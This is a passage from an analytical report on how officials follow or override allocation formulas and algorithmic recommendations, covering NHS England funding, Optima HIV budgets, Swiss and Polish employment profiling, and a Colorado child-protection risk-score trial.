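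NHS England (2013) explained the decision a year later. The board accepted that the formula accurately predicted the groups' spending, given the need that services were already meeting. But the formula took no account of unmet need, which was a particular problem in deprived areas. According to HFMA, the association of health service finance managers, the board worried that budgets would grow faster in places that already had the best health. The board had a duty to reduce health inequalities, and it also feared unintended effects from changing one formula while other parts of the health budget kept their old ones.

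A second, more practical reason was that an identical increase would keep funding stable in the groups' first year, according to a ministerial statement of 18 December 2012 (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2012). The board also ordered a review of the whole approach to allocations.

The objection about unmet need was a good reason to change the formula but a weaker one for a uniform increase, which does not respond to unmet need either. Giving every area 2.3% more keeps its share of the money the same, even if its population has changed. An area whose population had grown by 5% since the last proper calculation would have had 2.6% less per person. By December 2013, NHS England itself described the allocations as at least three years out of date, and a growing minority of groups expected to run deficits.

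The board's override can still be defended, but only on the board's reasons, because there are no results to compare. If the board had applied the formula and then revised it after the review, some areas would have gained money one year and lost it the next, just as new organisations were signing their first contracts. The override also spared poor areas a relative loss that might have been hard to reverse, though the size of that loss is disputed. The Guardian's *Poorest areas to get extra NHS money to tackle ill health* (2013) reported Labour MPs' claim that the planned change would move almost £1bn out of poor areas.

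In August 2013 the board published what each group would have received under the rejected formula, so that local organisations could compare this with the actual allocations and respond to the review.

### A number that the committee could not supply

In December 2013 the board adopted a new formula that based 10% of the groups' funding and 15% of primary care funding on a measure of deprivation, as a stand-in for unmet need. Analysts have since replaced that measure with avoidable deaths. They count these deaths for small areas, so that a poor district inside a prosperous region still raises the region's funding target.

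The committee recommends avoidable deaths as the best available measure, but NHS England reports that it has never found evidence for how much funding should depend on that measure. In 2026/27, the share that depends on it is 10.2% for core services, 15% for primary care and 5% for specialised services. NHS England describes the differences as a judgement about how much each kind of care can reduce unmet need and inequality.

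An invented example shows how much that judgement matters. Suppose a board has 3% of England's population when analysts weight it for ordinary need, and 4% when they weight it for avoidable deaths. At the present share of 10.2%, and leaving local costs aside, its part of the national budget is

0.898 × 3% + 0.102 × 4% = 3.102%

This is 3.4% more than the board would get without the adjustment, or about £132m more in 2026/27. The board would gain 1.7% if the share were 5%, and 5% if the share were 15%. Officials who choose the share exercise discretion inside the formula, so their choice changes the recommended allocation itself and never appears as an override.

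### How fast budgets move towards target

The formula set only target budgets for the groups. When the board adopted the 2013 formula, it considered seven options for the "pace of change", the speed at which actual budgets approach their targets. It chose the fourth, which gave every group at least an increase in line with inflation, and the most underfunded or fastest-growing groups up to 2.8% extra a year. The board could reopen such plans when the total funding changed. After the government announced another £1.98bn for 2015/16, Baumann's *Allocation of resources to NHS England and the commissioning sector for 2015/16* (2014) asked the board to approve revised allocations.

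HFMA's *Convergence reduces over-target ICB allocations* notes that the policy has been called "convergence" since the 2022/23 round. NHS England starts from last year's budget, adds growth for inflation, activity and local population change, and then applies a correction based on how far the board would then be from its target. A board more than 3% below target gets an extra 0.5%, and one more than 3% above loses 0.5%. For a board within 2.5% of its target, the correction is one tenth of the distance.

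NHS England's *Allocations (ICB core services) Baseline construction 2026/27* (2025) contains the results for every board. These five cover the range:

| Board | Distance from target before 2026/27 growth | Growth in 2026/27 | Distance after growth | Budget per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham and Solihull | −3.89% | 2.72% | −3.33% | £2,012 |
| Thames Valley | −2.03% | 3.09% | −1.85% | £1,749 |
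| Greater Manchester | −0.08% | 2.64% | −0.06% | £2,110 |
| Cheshire and Merseyside | +2.16% | 2.56% | +1.93% | £2,307 |
| Surrey and Sussex | +4.41% | 2.28% | +3.88% | £2,027 |

Measured against the funding formula, Birmingham and Solihull has the largest shortfall in England and Surrey and Sussex has the largest excess, yet they receive almost the same amount per person. Their budgets alone would not show which of the two was short of money.

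Convergence is deliberately slow. A board 2% below its target closes a tenth of the gap each year, so it will still be about 1% below after six or seven years if nothing else changes. Paying the targets in full in 2026/27 would have given Birmingham and Solihull an extra £201m, a rise of 6.3%, instead of £87m. It would also have cut the Surrey and Sussex budget by £97m, whereas under convergence that budget grows by £143m.

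NHS England says it is moving boards towards their funding targets slowly because those above target need stable services and those below can use only so much new money well in one year. Both reasons are plausible. A hospital cannot dismiss staff within four months of a formula change, and another may be unable to hire them that quickly. But the limit of half a percentage point a year is the same for every board, whatever its capacity to spend, so NHS England cannot use it to find out whether Birmingham, for example, could spend another £50m well this year.

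Before the 2026/27 growth, 31 of the 36 boards were within 2.5% of target. Moving all of them to target at once would have shifted about £880m, or 0.7% of the core budget. A different share for avoidable deaths could produce gaps of this size, which is a reason not to close them too quickly. The case for faster movement is much stronger for the few boards furthest from target.

### How Optima HIV finds the best split

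The English formula divides money by need and does not estimate what the money will achieve. Optima HIV, a model a research consortium developed with the World Bank, is designed to estimate that. *How should HIV resources be allocated?* (Stuart, Grobicki and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the model's use in 23 countries in Africa, Asia, Eastern Europe and Latin America. Each study began with a request from the national government.

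A team of officials, funders and modellers first divides the population by age, sex and behaviour that affects the risk of HIV, and lists the programmes that the money could pay for. The epidemic model then splits each group into compartments, such as people without HIV, people with undiagnosed HIV and people on treatment, and calculates how many move from one to another over time. In the simplest model of this kind, the number of new infections in a year is

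β × S × I / N

where S is the number of uninfected people, I the number who can transmit the virus, N the whole population, and β a rate that reflects how often people have risky contact and how often it transmits HIV. Condoms and clean needles lower β. Treatment lowers I, because people whose drugs suppress the virus rarely pass it on. Each infection that a programme prevents also prevents the later ones it would have caused, so modellers cannot judge a programme by its direct effects alone.

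The team adjusts the model until its estimates match the country's recorded figures for HIV prevalence, diagnoses and treatment as closely as possible. The team then needs a cost curve for each programme, which relates spending to the share of people reached and to what they do as a result. These curves usually flatten as spending rises, because the last people are the hardest to reach. Good data for the curves are scarce, and in most countries the teams relied partly on expert opinion.

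Finally, an algorithm searches for the split of the available money that comes closest to the government's objective, which can be fewer infections, fewer deaths or some combination from its national plan. The modellers compare the forecast under the best split with the forecast under the country's last reported pattern of spending.

### What the model recommended in 23 countries

On average, the recommendations raised treatment from 49% to 64% of the budget, which would have increased the share of people with HIV on treatment from 30% to 42%. Most of the extra money would come from programmes for the general population, such as information campaigns and mass testing. In 14 countries, many people already had a diagnosis but no treatment, and the recommendation was to treat them before looking for new cases. Prevention money would go mainly to the groups with the most new infections, often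 people who inject drugs, sex workers, and men who have sex with men.

In the 12 studies that aimed to minimise infections by 2020, the best split of the budget would have prevented an average of 18% of them. In the eight studies that looked ahead to 2030, the average was 25%, but it falls to 16% without Macedonia, which had about 900 people with HIV and a predicted reduction of 85%. For Argentina and Togo, the model could not improve on what the government was already doing.

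These gains are forecasts by the people who built the tool, and they share its weaknesses. Several countries had poor estimates of how many people inject drugs or sell sex, or of how many of them had HIV. The review also left out studies that governments wanted to keep confidential, so it may over-represent governments that were comfortable with the advice.

### The budgets of Sudan and Belarus

Stuart and colleagues single out Sudan and Belarus because their studies finished in time to influence the next budget.

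| | Sudan | Belarus |
|---|---|---|
| HIV budget before the study (2013) | $12.3m | $20.5m |
| Recommended increases | Treatment; programmes for sex workers and their clients, and for men who have sex with men | Treatment; opioid substitution; programmes for people who inject drugs |
| Recommended cuts | Programmes for the general population | Programmes for the general population |
| People with HIV on treatment, before and recommended | 6% and 12% | 32% and 46% |
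| Predicted effect by 2020 | 36% fewer infections | 7% fewer infections, 25% fewer deaths |
| Budget adopted | Closer to the recommended split, with a total of $9.9m | Closer to the recommended split |

Both governments moved closer to the recommended split but did not adopt it in full. Sudan's total budget also fell by a fifth. The model had estimated that Sudan needed about $16.5m to meet its national targets, 34% more than in 2013, even if it allocated the money in the best way. The final budget was about 60% of that $16.5m.

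A cut of this size changes the recommendation. Sixteen of the 23 studies tested different budgets, and all of them found that a country with very little money should fund a few programmes properly rather than cut every programme in proportion. Many governments faced the same choice when donors cut their HIV funding in 2025. Sudan's final budget should therefore be compared with the best split of $9.9m, because a sensible response to the cut could look like an override when compared with the best split of $12.3m.

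The model did not necessarily cause the shift. International targets were already pushing governments to treat more people, and no one knows what Sudan or Belarus would have done without a study. Stuart and colleagues report that most of the other countries used their study results to inform plans or priorities, but do not give figures for how much money moved.

### Why governments adopt only part of an optimal budget

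The simplest obstacle is timing. A study that arrives after the finance ministry has set the budget can at best influence the next year's, and by then the data are older and the minister may have changed. In these cases officials don't override the study's recommendations but simply don't use them, and the remedy is to start the study earlier.

Donors are a harder obstacle, because a health ministry cannot reallocate their money. *Recommendations for increasing the use of HIV/AIDS resource allocation models* (Lasry, Richter and Lutscher, 2009) describes how the American programme PEPFAR attached strict rules to its grants and generally kept them separate from other donors' money. The Global Fund, another large donor, set looser priorities. Very poor countries such as Malawi could write their own priorities, but they mostly accepted the programmes donors offered.

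Much of the remaining money is already committed to staff, buildings and supplies. *Using allocative efficiency analysis to inform health benefits package design* (Fraser-Hurt, Hou and colleagues, 2021) applied a related tool to the whole health budgets of Armenia, Côte d'Ivoire and Zimbabwe. In Armenia, the calculation excluded 44% of government health spending. Some of it paid for services that did not match any in the tool, and the rest went on salaries, infrastructure and consumables. The best split of the other 56% would have prevented 26% more ill health and early death than the existing one, but that figure does not apply to the whole budget.

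Past spending also has political defenders. Lasry and colleagues observe that governments commonly begin with last year's budget, that existing programmes expect renewal, and that a country's past spending is the best predictor of its future spending. Organisations that serve the general public would lose from Optima's recommendations, while those who would gain include people who sell sex or inject drugs, whom few politicians want to be seen favouring. Allocation models tend to select needle exchange among the first programmes to fund. In the United States, a federal spending law barred Washington, D.C., from using even its own local taxes for needle exchange until 2007, although the city had one of the country's highest HIV rates.

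Officials have good reason for some of these refusals. Where sex between men or drug use is a crime, a programme openly aimed at men who have sex with men or people who use drugs can put its clients and staff in danger. Stuart and colleagues suggest directing money to the districts where these groups live instead. If a health official knows what the police do with clinic records, the decision should take that private information into account.

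Officials may also distrust a model's results, sometimes with good reason. If modellers have no data on a high-risk group and use figures for the general population instead, a programme for that group can look wasteful when it is not. Lasry and colleagues found one published account of a model that local planning groups never used because they did not understand or accept it. They found few published examples of non-use, so nobody knows how common it is.

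The advice can also change. In 2002 economists argued that African governments should put preventing HIV ahead of treating it, because prevention would save more lives for the money. Critics replied that society has a duty to treat people who are already sick, an argument close to the rule of rescue in Oregon. In 2018 Stuart and colleagues reported that expanding treatment was generally an efficient use of money. By then drugs had become much cheaper, and trials had shown that they also prevent transmission. A government that had rejected the 2002 advice on moral grounds would have been closer to the 2018 advice.

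### What constraints cost in health

In *The influence of constraints on the efficient allocation of resources*, Stopard, McGillen and colleagues (2019) estimated how many infections result from such constraints. They modelled HIV in Tanzania from 2016 to 2030 with four kinds of programme: advice on behaviour, male circumcision, preventive drugs for uninfected people, and community testing with immediate treatment. They first found the mix that prevented the most infections for a given budget, then imposed three rules, separately and together.

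The first rule imitates a donor's earmark by requiring any province that receives money to begin with preventive drugs for heterosexual women other than sex workers. The second imitates an international target by requiring testing and treatment for 90% of people with HIV in any province that receives prevention money. The third keeps each province's funding close to what it would get under a single national strategy, but still lets planners choose the best programmes within each province.

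| Rule, with a budget of $0.1bn | Infections prevented | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 183,000 | |
| Provinces keep their totals | about 163,000 | 11% |
| Earmark for preventive drugs | about 33,000 | 82% |
| 90% target for testing and treatment | about 20,000 | 89% |
| All three | about 7,000 | 96% |

In this model, fixing how much each province gets does little harm, but forcing provinces to buy a particular programme first can waste nearly everything. A donor who wants to protect one region's funding therefore does much less harm than one who insists on a particular intervention.

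The largest losses are not an estimate for Tanzania, whose budget for the period would have been about $9.5bn, or 95 times the budget in the table, if the main donors had kept up their contributions. At $32bn the three rules together cause a loss of only 0.5%, because there is enough money for both the required programmes and the efficient ones. The model also funds each programme either at a preset coverage or not at all, so with a tiny budget an expensive required programme can crowd out everything else. A real ministry might start that programme on a small scale. The authors chose the rules to resemble real ones but describe them as arbitrary. Runs for Benin and South Africa gave broadly similar results.

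The study also estimates the benefit of knowing about problems early. In one scenario, clinics can reach only 45% of people with testing and treatment, half of what planners assumed. With the same $0.1bn, the loss is 6% if planners know this when they divide the money and 12% if they find out after the clinics have received it. Similarly, the manager who knows that a programme has lost its nurses has information that is most useful before the ministry approves the budget.

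### Building the constraints into the model

Modellers can build practical and political limits into the calculation when officials object that an optimal budget ignores them. For example, if a ministry cannot cut an existing programme, Stuart and colleagues, in their 2022 guide, set that programme's current budget as a minimum, and the algorithm finds the best split within that limit. Several of the national HIV studies worked this way. When a government judged the first recommendation politically or practically impossible, the team could run the search again with further conditions.

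Adding these conditions to the software is better than giving a ministry a plan that nobody can carry out, since a ministry that rejects an impossible plan may fall back on last year's budget. But with enough conditions, the existing budget is the only one that meets them all, and the software will report it as optimal. Some conditions describe facts, such as a signed contract or a shortage of nurses, while others describe what a minister would prefer, and the algebra doesn't distinguish between them.

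The way to keep them apart is to run the search with and without each condition and publish both results. The difference is the number of additional infections or deaths that result from the condition. Lasry and colleagues make a similar recommendation, to compare the existing budget with the alternatives and draw attention to the most restrictive conditions so that people know which are worth lobbying to change. A donor who learns that an earmark leads to thousands more infections may drop it, or may decide that its purpose justifies them.

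Conditions also make overrides harder to count. If a government objects to a recommendation and the team reruns the model to address the objection, the adopted budget will closely match the final recommendation even though officials rejected the first one. An auditor would need both versions to detect the override. The 2022 guide also warns that simple software interfaces make these models available to people with no mathematical training but hide the underlying assumptions, which makes misuse more likely.

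## Employment programmes in Switzerland and Poland

Employment offices make thousands of separate decisions, unlike governments setting a national budget, so researchers can test recommendations in a randomised trial. In 2005 the Swiss government gave some caseworkers a prediction of how well each programme would work for each client, and withheld the predictions from others in the same offices. Both groups chose the recommended programmes equally often. From 2014 to 2019, clerks in Poland used a computed score to sort unemployed people and changed the result in at most a few percent of cases.

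### How well Swiss caseworkers chose on their own

Switzerland rebuilt its unemployment insurance in 1996, after a recession had pushed unemployment to record levels. Each canton had to provide a minimum number of places on courses and in subsidised jobs. Caseworkers assigned clients to these programmes, and clients who refused had their benefits suspended. Evaluations then found that the programmes did little for employment on average and sometimes reduced it. The government wanted to keep the programmes but match people to them better.

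In *What is the value added by caseworkers?* (2005), Lechner and Smith studied how Swiss caseworkers had assigned clients to employment programmes in 1998. They estimated how many clients would have found work under random assignment and under a statistical rule based on clients' recorded characteristics. The caseworkers' choices led to about the same employment rate as random assignment. The statistical rule did substantially better, even when limited to the places available.

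These estimates come from records rather than a trial. The researchers compared people with similar histories who had gone to different programmes. If caseworkers sent their least motivated clients to one programme, and the records did not capture motivation, that programme would look worse than it was. The Swiss records were unusually detailed, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

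Lechner and Smith offer three possible reasons for the poor result. Caseworkers may have lacked the knowledge to pick the best programme, or they may have had another aim, such as giving the most expensive services to the worst-off clients. The federal rules on minimum participation may also have forced offices to fill places with whoever was available. Better predictions would help only with the lack of knowledge.

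Caseworkers had few chances to learn what worked. During the 2005 trial, which lasted about seven months, the typical caseworker advised 163 people. Behncke and colleagues point out that caseworkers usually know whether a client left for a job but often not what happened afterwards. If the client loses that job, another office or caseworker may take the case, whereas a national database can track the same person for years.

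### How the Swiss system made its recommendations

The system, called Statistically Assisted Programme Selection, estimated one quantity for every client and every type of programme:

E[Y(r) | X]

Y(r) is the number of months the client would spend in stable employment over the next year if they started programme r now, and X stands for the client's characteristics, such as age, education, work history and time out of work. A job counted as stable if it lasted at least three months. The recommended programme had the highest estimate. This ranks programmes by benefit rather than by risk, because "no programme" was one of the options and the caseworker could compare the others with it.

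The researchers built the predictions from the records of 460,442 people aged 25 to 55 who had registered as jobseekers between 2001 and 2003, with work histories going back to 1990. Behncke and colleagues give this example of what a caseworker might see for one client:

| Option | Predicted months in stable employment |
|---|---|
| No programme for now | 6.7 |
| Computer course | 6.1 |
| Further training in the client's occupation | 5.7 |
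| Language course | 4.1 |
| Employment programme | 3.0 |
| Job search or personality course | 2.7 |

The statistically best options here were "no programme" and the computer course, which the data could not reliably separate. The screen showed the best options in green and the worst in red. For some clients only one option was green. For others all of them were, so the caseworker could see that the prediction was of little use for that person. Caseworkers could choose any option, but the researchers advised them to pick a green one, with a slight preference for the highest number.

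The researchers randomly gave 146 caseworkers in 21 offices access to the predictions, while 137 received no access. They randomised caseworkers rather than clients because a caseworker who saw predictions for half of their clients might have applied what they learned to the other half. They had already removed caseworkers who said they did not want to take part, so the remaining group was fairly willing. Each participant received an hour's introduction and a login, and nobody gained or lost anything by following the advice.

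### What the caseworkers did with the predictions

Caseworkers opened the predictions for 37% of their clients. Individual rates ranged from zero, for 21 caseworkers, to 83%. In Geneva, where the government was testing another profiling tool at the same time, caseworkers hardly used the system, and the researchers left the canton out of the main comparison. Elsewhere, caseworkers were more likely to check the predictions for people who had been unemployed repeatedly, and they checked less often as the months passed.

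For nearly two-thirds of clients, then, the outcome was non-use. Opening a prediction did not change the choice of programme either:

| How often the assignment matched the recommendation | Caseworkers with access | Caseworkers without access |
|---|---|---|
| Top recommendation, within 90 days | 12% | 12% |
| Any of the best options, within 90 days | 29% | 29% |
| Any of the best options, among the first three assignments by the end of 2006 | 35% | 36% |
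| Top recommendation, counting only clients who were sent to a programme | 27% | 26% |

The right-hand column is based on predictions that the researchers computed for the other group's clients but kept hidden. Caseworkers who never saw the advice matched it just as often as those who did. Without this comparison, an evaluator would probably have reported that caseworkers followed the advice for 29% of clients and considered that a modest but respectable start.

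Some caseworkers' choices would match the system's top recommendation by chance. In Bern, that recommendation was "no programme" for about 10% of clients, and caseworkers with access to the predictions assigned no programme to 65%. If they had ignored the predictions, their choices would still have matched the recommendation of "no programme" for about 7% of clients. Chance matches on the other options bring the total to nearly 10%. The actual match rate was 10% with access and 9% without, so the caseworkers' choices were almost unrelated to the system's recommendations. This is consistent with Lechner and Smith's finding that unaided allocation did no better than random assignment.

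The researchers also estimated the effect of opening a prediction by dividing the difference in match rates between the two randomised groups by the share of predictions opened. Directly comparing clients whose predictions were opened with the rest would have been misleading, because caseworkers chose whom to look up. If caseworkers had switched to the top recommendation for 10 of every 100 clients they looked up, the match rate would have been 3.7 percentage points higher in the group with access, but it was no higher than in the group without. In Zürich there was a hint of an effect among clients sent to a programme (34% against 27%), but it did not appear consistently across different ways of measuring.

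Employment did not clearly change, which is unsurprising because the assignments were the same. The trial therefore cannot show whether following the predictions would have helped anyone. There is some encouraging evidence from Michigan, where a pilot compared referring welfare recipients to services by targeting with referring them at random. Behncke and colleagues report that the evaluation suggested targeting improved employment at a reasonable cost.

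Tuite (2026) writes in *Digital Welfare & the Limits of Human Oversight* that public employment services are increasingly turning to large language models and other AI. A service that tests such a tool can use the Swiss check, provided it stores the tool's recommendations even when staff are not shown them.

### Why they made no difference

The match rates and the overall pattern of assignments rule out the explanation that caseworkers already agreed with the system and had nothing to change. In Zürich, the system ranked a programme of some kind first for 92% of clients, but caseworkers sent only 30% to one. It recommended language courses for 32% of clients, but fewer than 5% took one as their first programme.

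The system picked the best programme for each client without considering its cost or how many places were available. If every caseworker in Zürich had followed the recommendations, the offices would have needed roughly three times as many places, minus those for people who found work before their course began. Caseworkers who knew about the waiting lists had good reason to disregard some of the advice. They would also have known which English course suited a client, while the system distinguished only between broad categories of programme and relied on data from courses that had since changed.

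Private information of this kind can justify many individual overrides. It is a weaker explanation for why the predictions had no measurable influence, since the prediction for an available computer course can still be useful to someone who knows about a waiting list.

Behncke and colleagues suspect that Swiss caseworkers were overconfident, a tendency that laboratory experiments on algorithmic advice also examine. The caseworkers may have trusted their own experience more than any statistical estimate. If Lechner and Smith are right, that trust was misplaced, at least with regard to employment. But the trial did not measure confidence, so overconfidence is an inference from what the caseworkers did.

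Caseworkers may also have had other goals for their clients. In the survey of their goals for low-skilled jobseekers, only about a quarter put rapid return to work first. But about 60% put either a rapid or a lasting return first, and a prediction of months in stable jobs was relevant to both goals. Different goals could explain a weak response to the predictions, but are unlikely to explain the absence of any response.

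The lack of any incentive to use the system probably mattered more. A caseworker had to log in, download a report and perhaps reconsider a plan she had already discussed with the client, while ignoring the system took no effort and had no consequences.

A Swiss caseworker might also have had a reason to want the trial to fail, because success could lead the government to introduce the system nationwide and make its recommendations binding. Canadian caseworkers had similar fears about Canada's abandoned Service and Outcome Measurement System. Their ministry was about to reorganise, which made the threat to their jobs more believable, and it deleted the database in 2002. The Swiss trial offers no direct evidence of such fears, and its data do not show whether a caseworker was protecting her discretion or was merely busy.

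These systems can be abandoned for reasons other than staff resistance. The American state of Georgia developed the Frontline Decision Support System, which showed staff the sequence of services that had most often led similar clients to a job. Two career centres tried it. Then a recession sharply increased benefit claims, a change of computer system slowed routine work, and the official who had championed the project left for a federal post. Georgia dropped the system without evaluating its effects.

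The Swiss researchers changed their advice. In their 2007 version, Behncke and colleagues concluded that a government wanting caseworkers to use such a system must either restrict their discretion or reward them for complying. In 2009 they proposed paying bonuses only during a pilot, so that evaluators could find out whether the predictions work. The later advice is better supported, because nobody had shown that following this system would put more people into work, and a permanent bonus would reward caseworkers for ignoring what they knew about their clients.

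### Poland's three profiles

Poland faced a different problem. When its labour ministry began work on profiling in 2012, more than two million people were registered as unemployed. About 90% of them had legal priority for help, but in 2011 fewer than 13% received a place on a programme. Local clerks effectively decided who got one. Local governments had run the employment offices since 2000, so the ministry had no direct authority over the clerks, but it could propose laws and supply the software.

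*Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) reconstructs how that software worked. The software took the answers to eight questions, including age, sex and education, from existing records. The clerk interviewed the unemployed person and answered another 16 questions by choosing from fixed lists. Each answer, or combination of answers, earned between 0 and 8 points, with more points for people the ministry considered harder to employ. The software added up the points for "distance from the labour market" and "readiness to enter or return to the labour market", multiplied the sums by coefficients, and compared the result with fixed cutoffs to propose one of three profiles.

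People in profile I received help finding a vacancy and, if the office considered them justified, certain other services. People in profile II had access to the widest range of programmes, in return for stricter obligations. People in profile III did not have to look for work, but they could not join any regular programme, and the special programmes meant for them hardly existed.

Officials tuned the formula so that about 20% of the unemployed would fall into profile I, 60% into profile II and 20% into profile III, an objective that had little to do with their individual prospects. They later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%, which the ministry estimated affected more than a tenth of the unemployed. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, reports that the actual shares were 2%, 65% and 33%.

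The Polish score was neither a risk score nor an estimate of treatment benefit. In *Are the algorithms misleading?*, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found that it failed basic methodological standards, because the data were unreliable and the ministry had adjusted the formula to fit its prior assumptions. Some answers were also scored strangely, such as an offer to work without a contract, which earned credit for readiness although Polish labour law requires a written contract.

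### How often clerks changed the profile

A clerk could reject the computed profile. *Poland*, a report by AlgorithmWatch, which investigates automated decisions, cites early statistics indicating that clerks did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) puts the figure below 4%. Both figures are low, and they may differ because they cover different periods. Clerks mostly lacked the time to think decisions through, and they worried about trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a change.

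Clerks deferred to the software, but seemingly not because they trusted it. In an official evaluation, 44% of local offices said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. The term "automation bias" poorly describes a clerk who accepts a score she considers useless because rejecting it would take time and might get her into trouble.

The recorded rate also leaves out overrides made through the answers fed into the computer. Clerks entered most of the answers themselves, and some chose answers that would produce the profile they wanted. The database would then show that the clerk had accepted the computer's result. AlgorithmWatch found that in many offices the result was effectively the decision, in others it was one part of a broader assessment, and sometimes clerks adjusted it to suit the unemployed person.

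### Opposite defaults

| | Switzerland, 2005 | Poland, 2014–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| What the software produced | Predicted months in work for each programme | One of three profiles |
| How the official came to see it | Logged in and downloaded it | Completed a compulsory questionnaire |
| What following it required | Choosing the programme and finding a place | Accepting the profile |
| What departing from it required | Nothing | Choosing another profile and justifying it |
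| Agreement with the software | 12%, the same as without access | More than 96% |

In both countries, officials formally made the final decision, and most did what took the least effort. A Swiss caseworker who did nothing kept her own plan. Polish clerks had to assign every unemployed person a profile, and the easiest way was to accept the computer's, since they had to give reasons only if they disagreed with it.

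The two agreement rates are not directly comparable. Poland had no control group, so nobody knows how often clerks would have chosen the same profile unaided. Chance produces a lot of agreement when there are only three profiles and about two-thirds of people are in one of them. A clerk who assigned profiles at random in the actual proportions would match the computer 53% of the time, though chance alone cannot explain a rate above 96%.

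The recommendations also affected different parts of the job. Choosing a programme was central to a Swiss caseworker's work, and accepting the prediction meant giving up a judgement she had probably already made. A Polish clerk could offer only what a person's profile allowed, but she still chose the programme for people in profile II. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish system, argues that researchers have concentrated on the mental limits of people who oversee algorithms and neglected their working conditions. It identifies factors in policy, organisation, professional practice and technology that shaped how clerks supervised the software.

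The effort of departing from a recommendation seems the most likely cause of the contrast, since it fits both the Swiss non-use and the reasons Polish clerks gave. But the countries also differed in workload, management and the legal force of the result, and comparing two cases cannot separate the effects of these differences. An employment service could test the effect of effort by randomly assigning which caseworkers must justify departing from a recommendation and which must also justify accepting it.

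Following algorithmic recommendations more closely would have had very different value in the two countries. Swiss caseworkers may have missed useful advice by not doing so. Polish clerks followed a formula that was not designed to predict who would benefit, and as a result about a third of the unemployed lost access to regular programmes.

### The ruling of 2018

The law gave unemployed people no right to learn how the software had reached their profile or to challenge the result, though many complained through the administrative courts. The ministry kept the scoring rules secret, arguing that people would manipulate their answers. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, won access in court and published the questions and the points. This helped people understand their profiles and helped some of them game the score.

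Poland's Supreme Audit Office judged the system ineffective and warned that it could lead to discrimination. The rules scored women differently from men, and single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III. The Human Rights Commissioner took the system to the Constitutional Tribunal because Parliament had left the list of personal data used for profiling to a ministerial regulation, when the constitution required it to be in a statute.

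The tribunal agreed in 2018. Its decision did not depend on whether the score was accurate or whether clerks checked it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur observe that moving the list into a statute would not have fixed the mismatch between the law and the formula. The government could have asked parliament for that amendment and kept the profiles, but it chose to abolish them, and the offices stopped using the system in 2019.

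## Child protection investigations in the United States

The Swiss predictions did not change what caseworkers chose. In a Colorado trial, social workers who could see a risk score did not investigate high-scoring children more often, but the children whose cases they discussed had fewer hospital admissions for injuries afterward.

### The decision and the score

American child protection agencies receive about four million calls a year, concerning a tenth of the country's children. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes how one large Colorado county handles these calls. On weekday mornings, teams of about five social workers review the latest reports. They read out the details of each call, look up the family's records, and have only minutes to agree unanimously on whether to send an investigator. They send one for about 30% of children.

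An unnecessary investigation can be intrusive and traumatic for a family, and a child may suffer further abuse if the agency wrongly decides not to investigate. In California, most children with a first confirmed case of maltreatment between 2014 and 2019 had an earlier report that the agency did not investigate.

The county's tool scores each child from 1 to 20 on how likely the agency is to remove the child to foster care within two years. Rhema Vaithianathan and colleagues at the Centre for Social Data Analytics built it from about 500,000 records of past reports. The chance of removal is below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. If one child later goes into foster care and another does not, the model ranks the first child higher about 76% of the time.

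The model uses several hundred facts about the household, mostly its earlier contact with child protection. It leaves out race, ethnicity and disability. It also leaves out the allegation in the new call, because the text of new calls does not reach the state's servers. A child with no history can therefore score low even when the caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. A child with a long history will probably score high even if the new call describes nothing that legally counts as abuse or neglect.

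The tool therefore made no recommendation. A team that passed over a high-scoring child departed from the order that a ranking by risk would give, but did not override an instruction.

### The Colorado trial

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children in 2,832 reports. The researchers randomised households, and children who were reported again stayed in the same group. The team could look up scores for one group after hearing the details of the call, but the same screen showed no score for the other group.

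Managers encouraged the teams to look at the tool's score but did not require it. The teams wrote down a score in 73% of the cases where one was available, so they consulted the tool at least that often. That is about twice the Swiss rate, perhaps because the Colorado teams were already going through a family's records together.

To measure harm without relying on the agency's judgements, the researchers used statewide hospital records, starting 30 days after each child's first report in the trial. They had chosen in advance six kinds of visit that earlier research links to abuse or neglect.

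| Hospital visits per 100 children | Without the tool | Change with the tool | Probability of so large a difference if the tool had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 54.3 | −13% | 11% |
| Injury | 16.6 | −21% | 7% |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −12% | 34% |
| Drug or alcohol exposure | 7.9 | −44% | 6% |
| Diagnosis of maltreatment | 1.2 | −16% | 59% |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 14% |

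None of these results is convincing alone. Grimon and Mills combined them into a harm index, which was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with the tool. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur 4.6% of the time. For comparison, children whom the agency removed during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than the rest.

This is fairly good evidence of a benefit, though one more trial could easily change that conclusion. The researchers registered the six outcomes before the trial but not the method of combining them, and a simple count of separate visits gives a weaker result (a 13% fall, with a 10% probability of arising by chance). Repeat reports and removals did not clearly change, although the trial was too small to detect even a large effect on removals. However, all six outcomes moved in the same direction. A temporary fault hid the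 score from the team for about a tenth of the children in the tool group, and those children fared no better than the other group.

### Better choices without following the score

Teams investigated about the same share of children with and without the tool, and in both groups the chance of an investigation barely rose with the tool's score. An evaluator who measured only whether teams followed the scores would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

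The teams had reasons not to work down the list. The law and the content of the call decide many cases regardless of the family's history. Investigators had also visited 30% of the highest-scoring children within the previous year, so another visit might have added little. As with jobseekers, being at high risk does not imply benefiting greatly from intervention.

Teams with the tool chose different children to investigate at a given score. Because assignment was random, the two groups of children faced the same danger on average before any decision. Among children whom the teams decided not to investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the group with the tool. No investigator followed up those reports, so the most likely explanation is that teams with the tool were better at recognising children who were safe. Investigators, who did not see the scores, also found injuries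 on 11% of the children they visited in the tool group, compared with 6% in the group without it.

Suppose two children both score 17 because of old reports of neglect. The new call about one child concerns a missed school day, while the call about the other reports that a man with a violent record has just moved in. The score doesn't distinguish between the two cases because it uses no information from the call. A team that gets the history summarised in one number may have more attention left for the new information.

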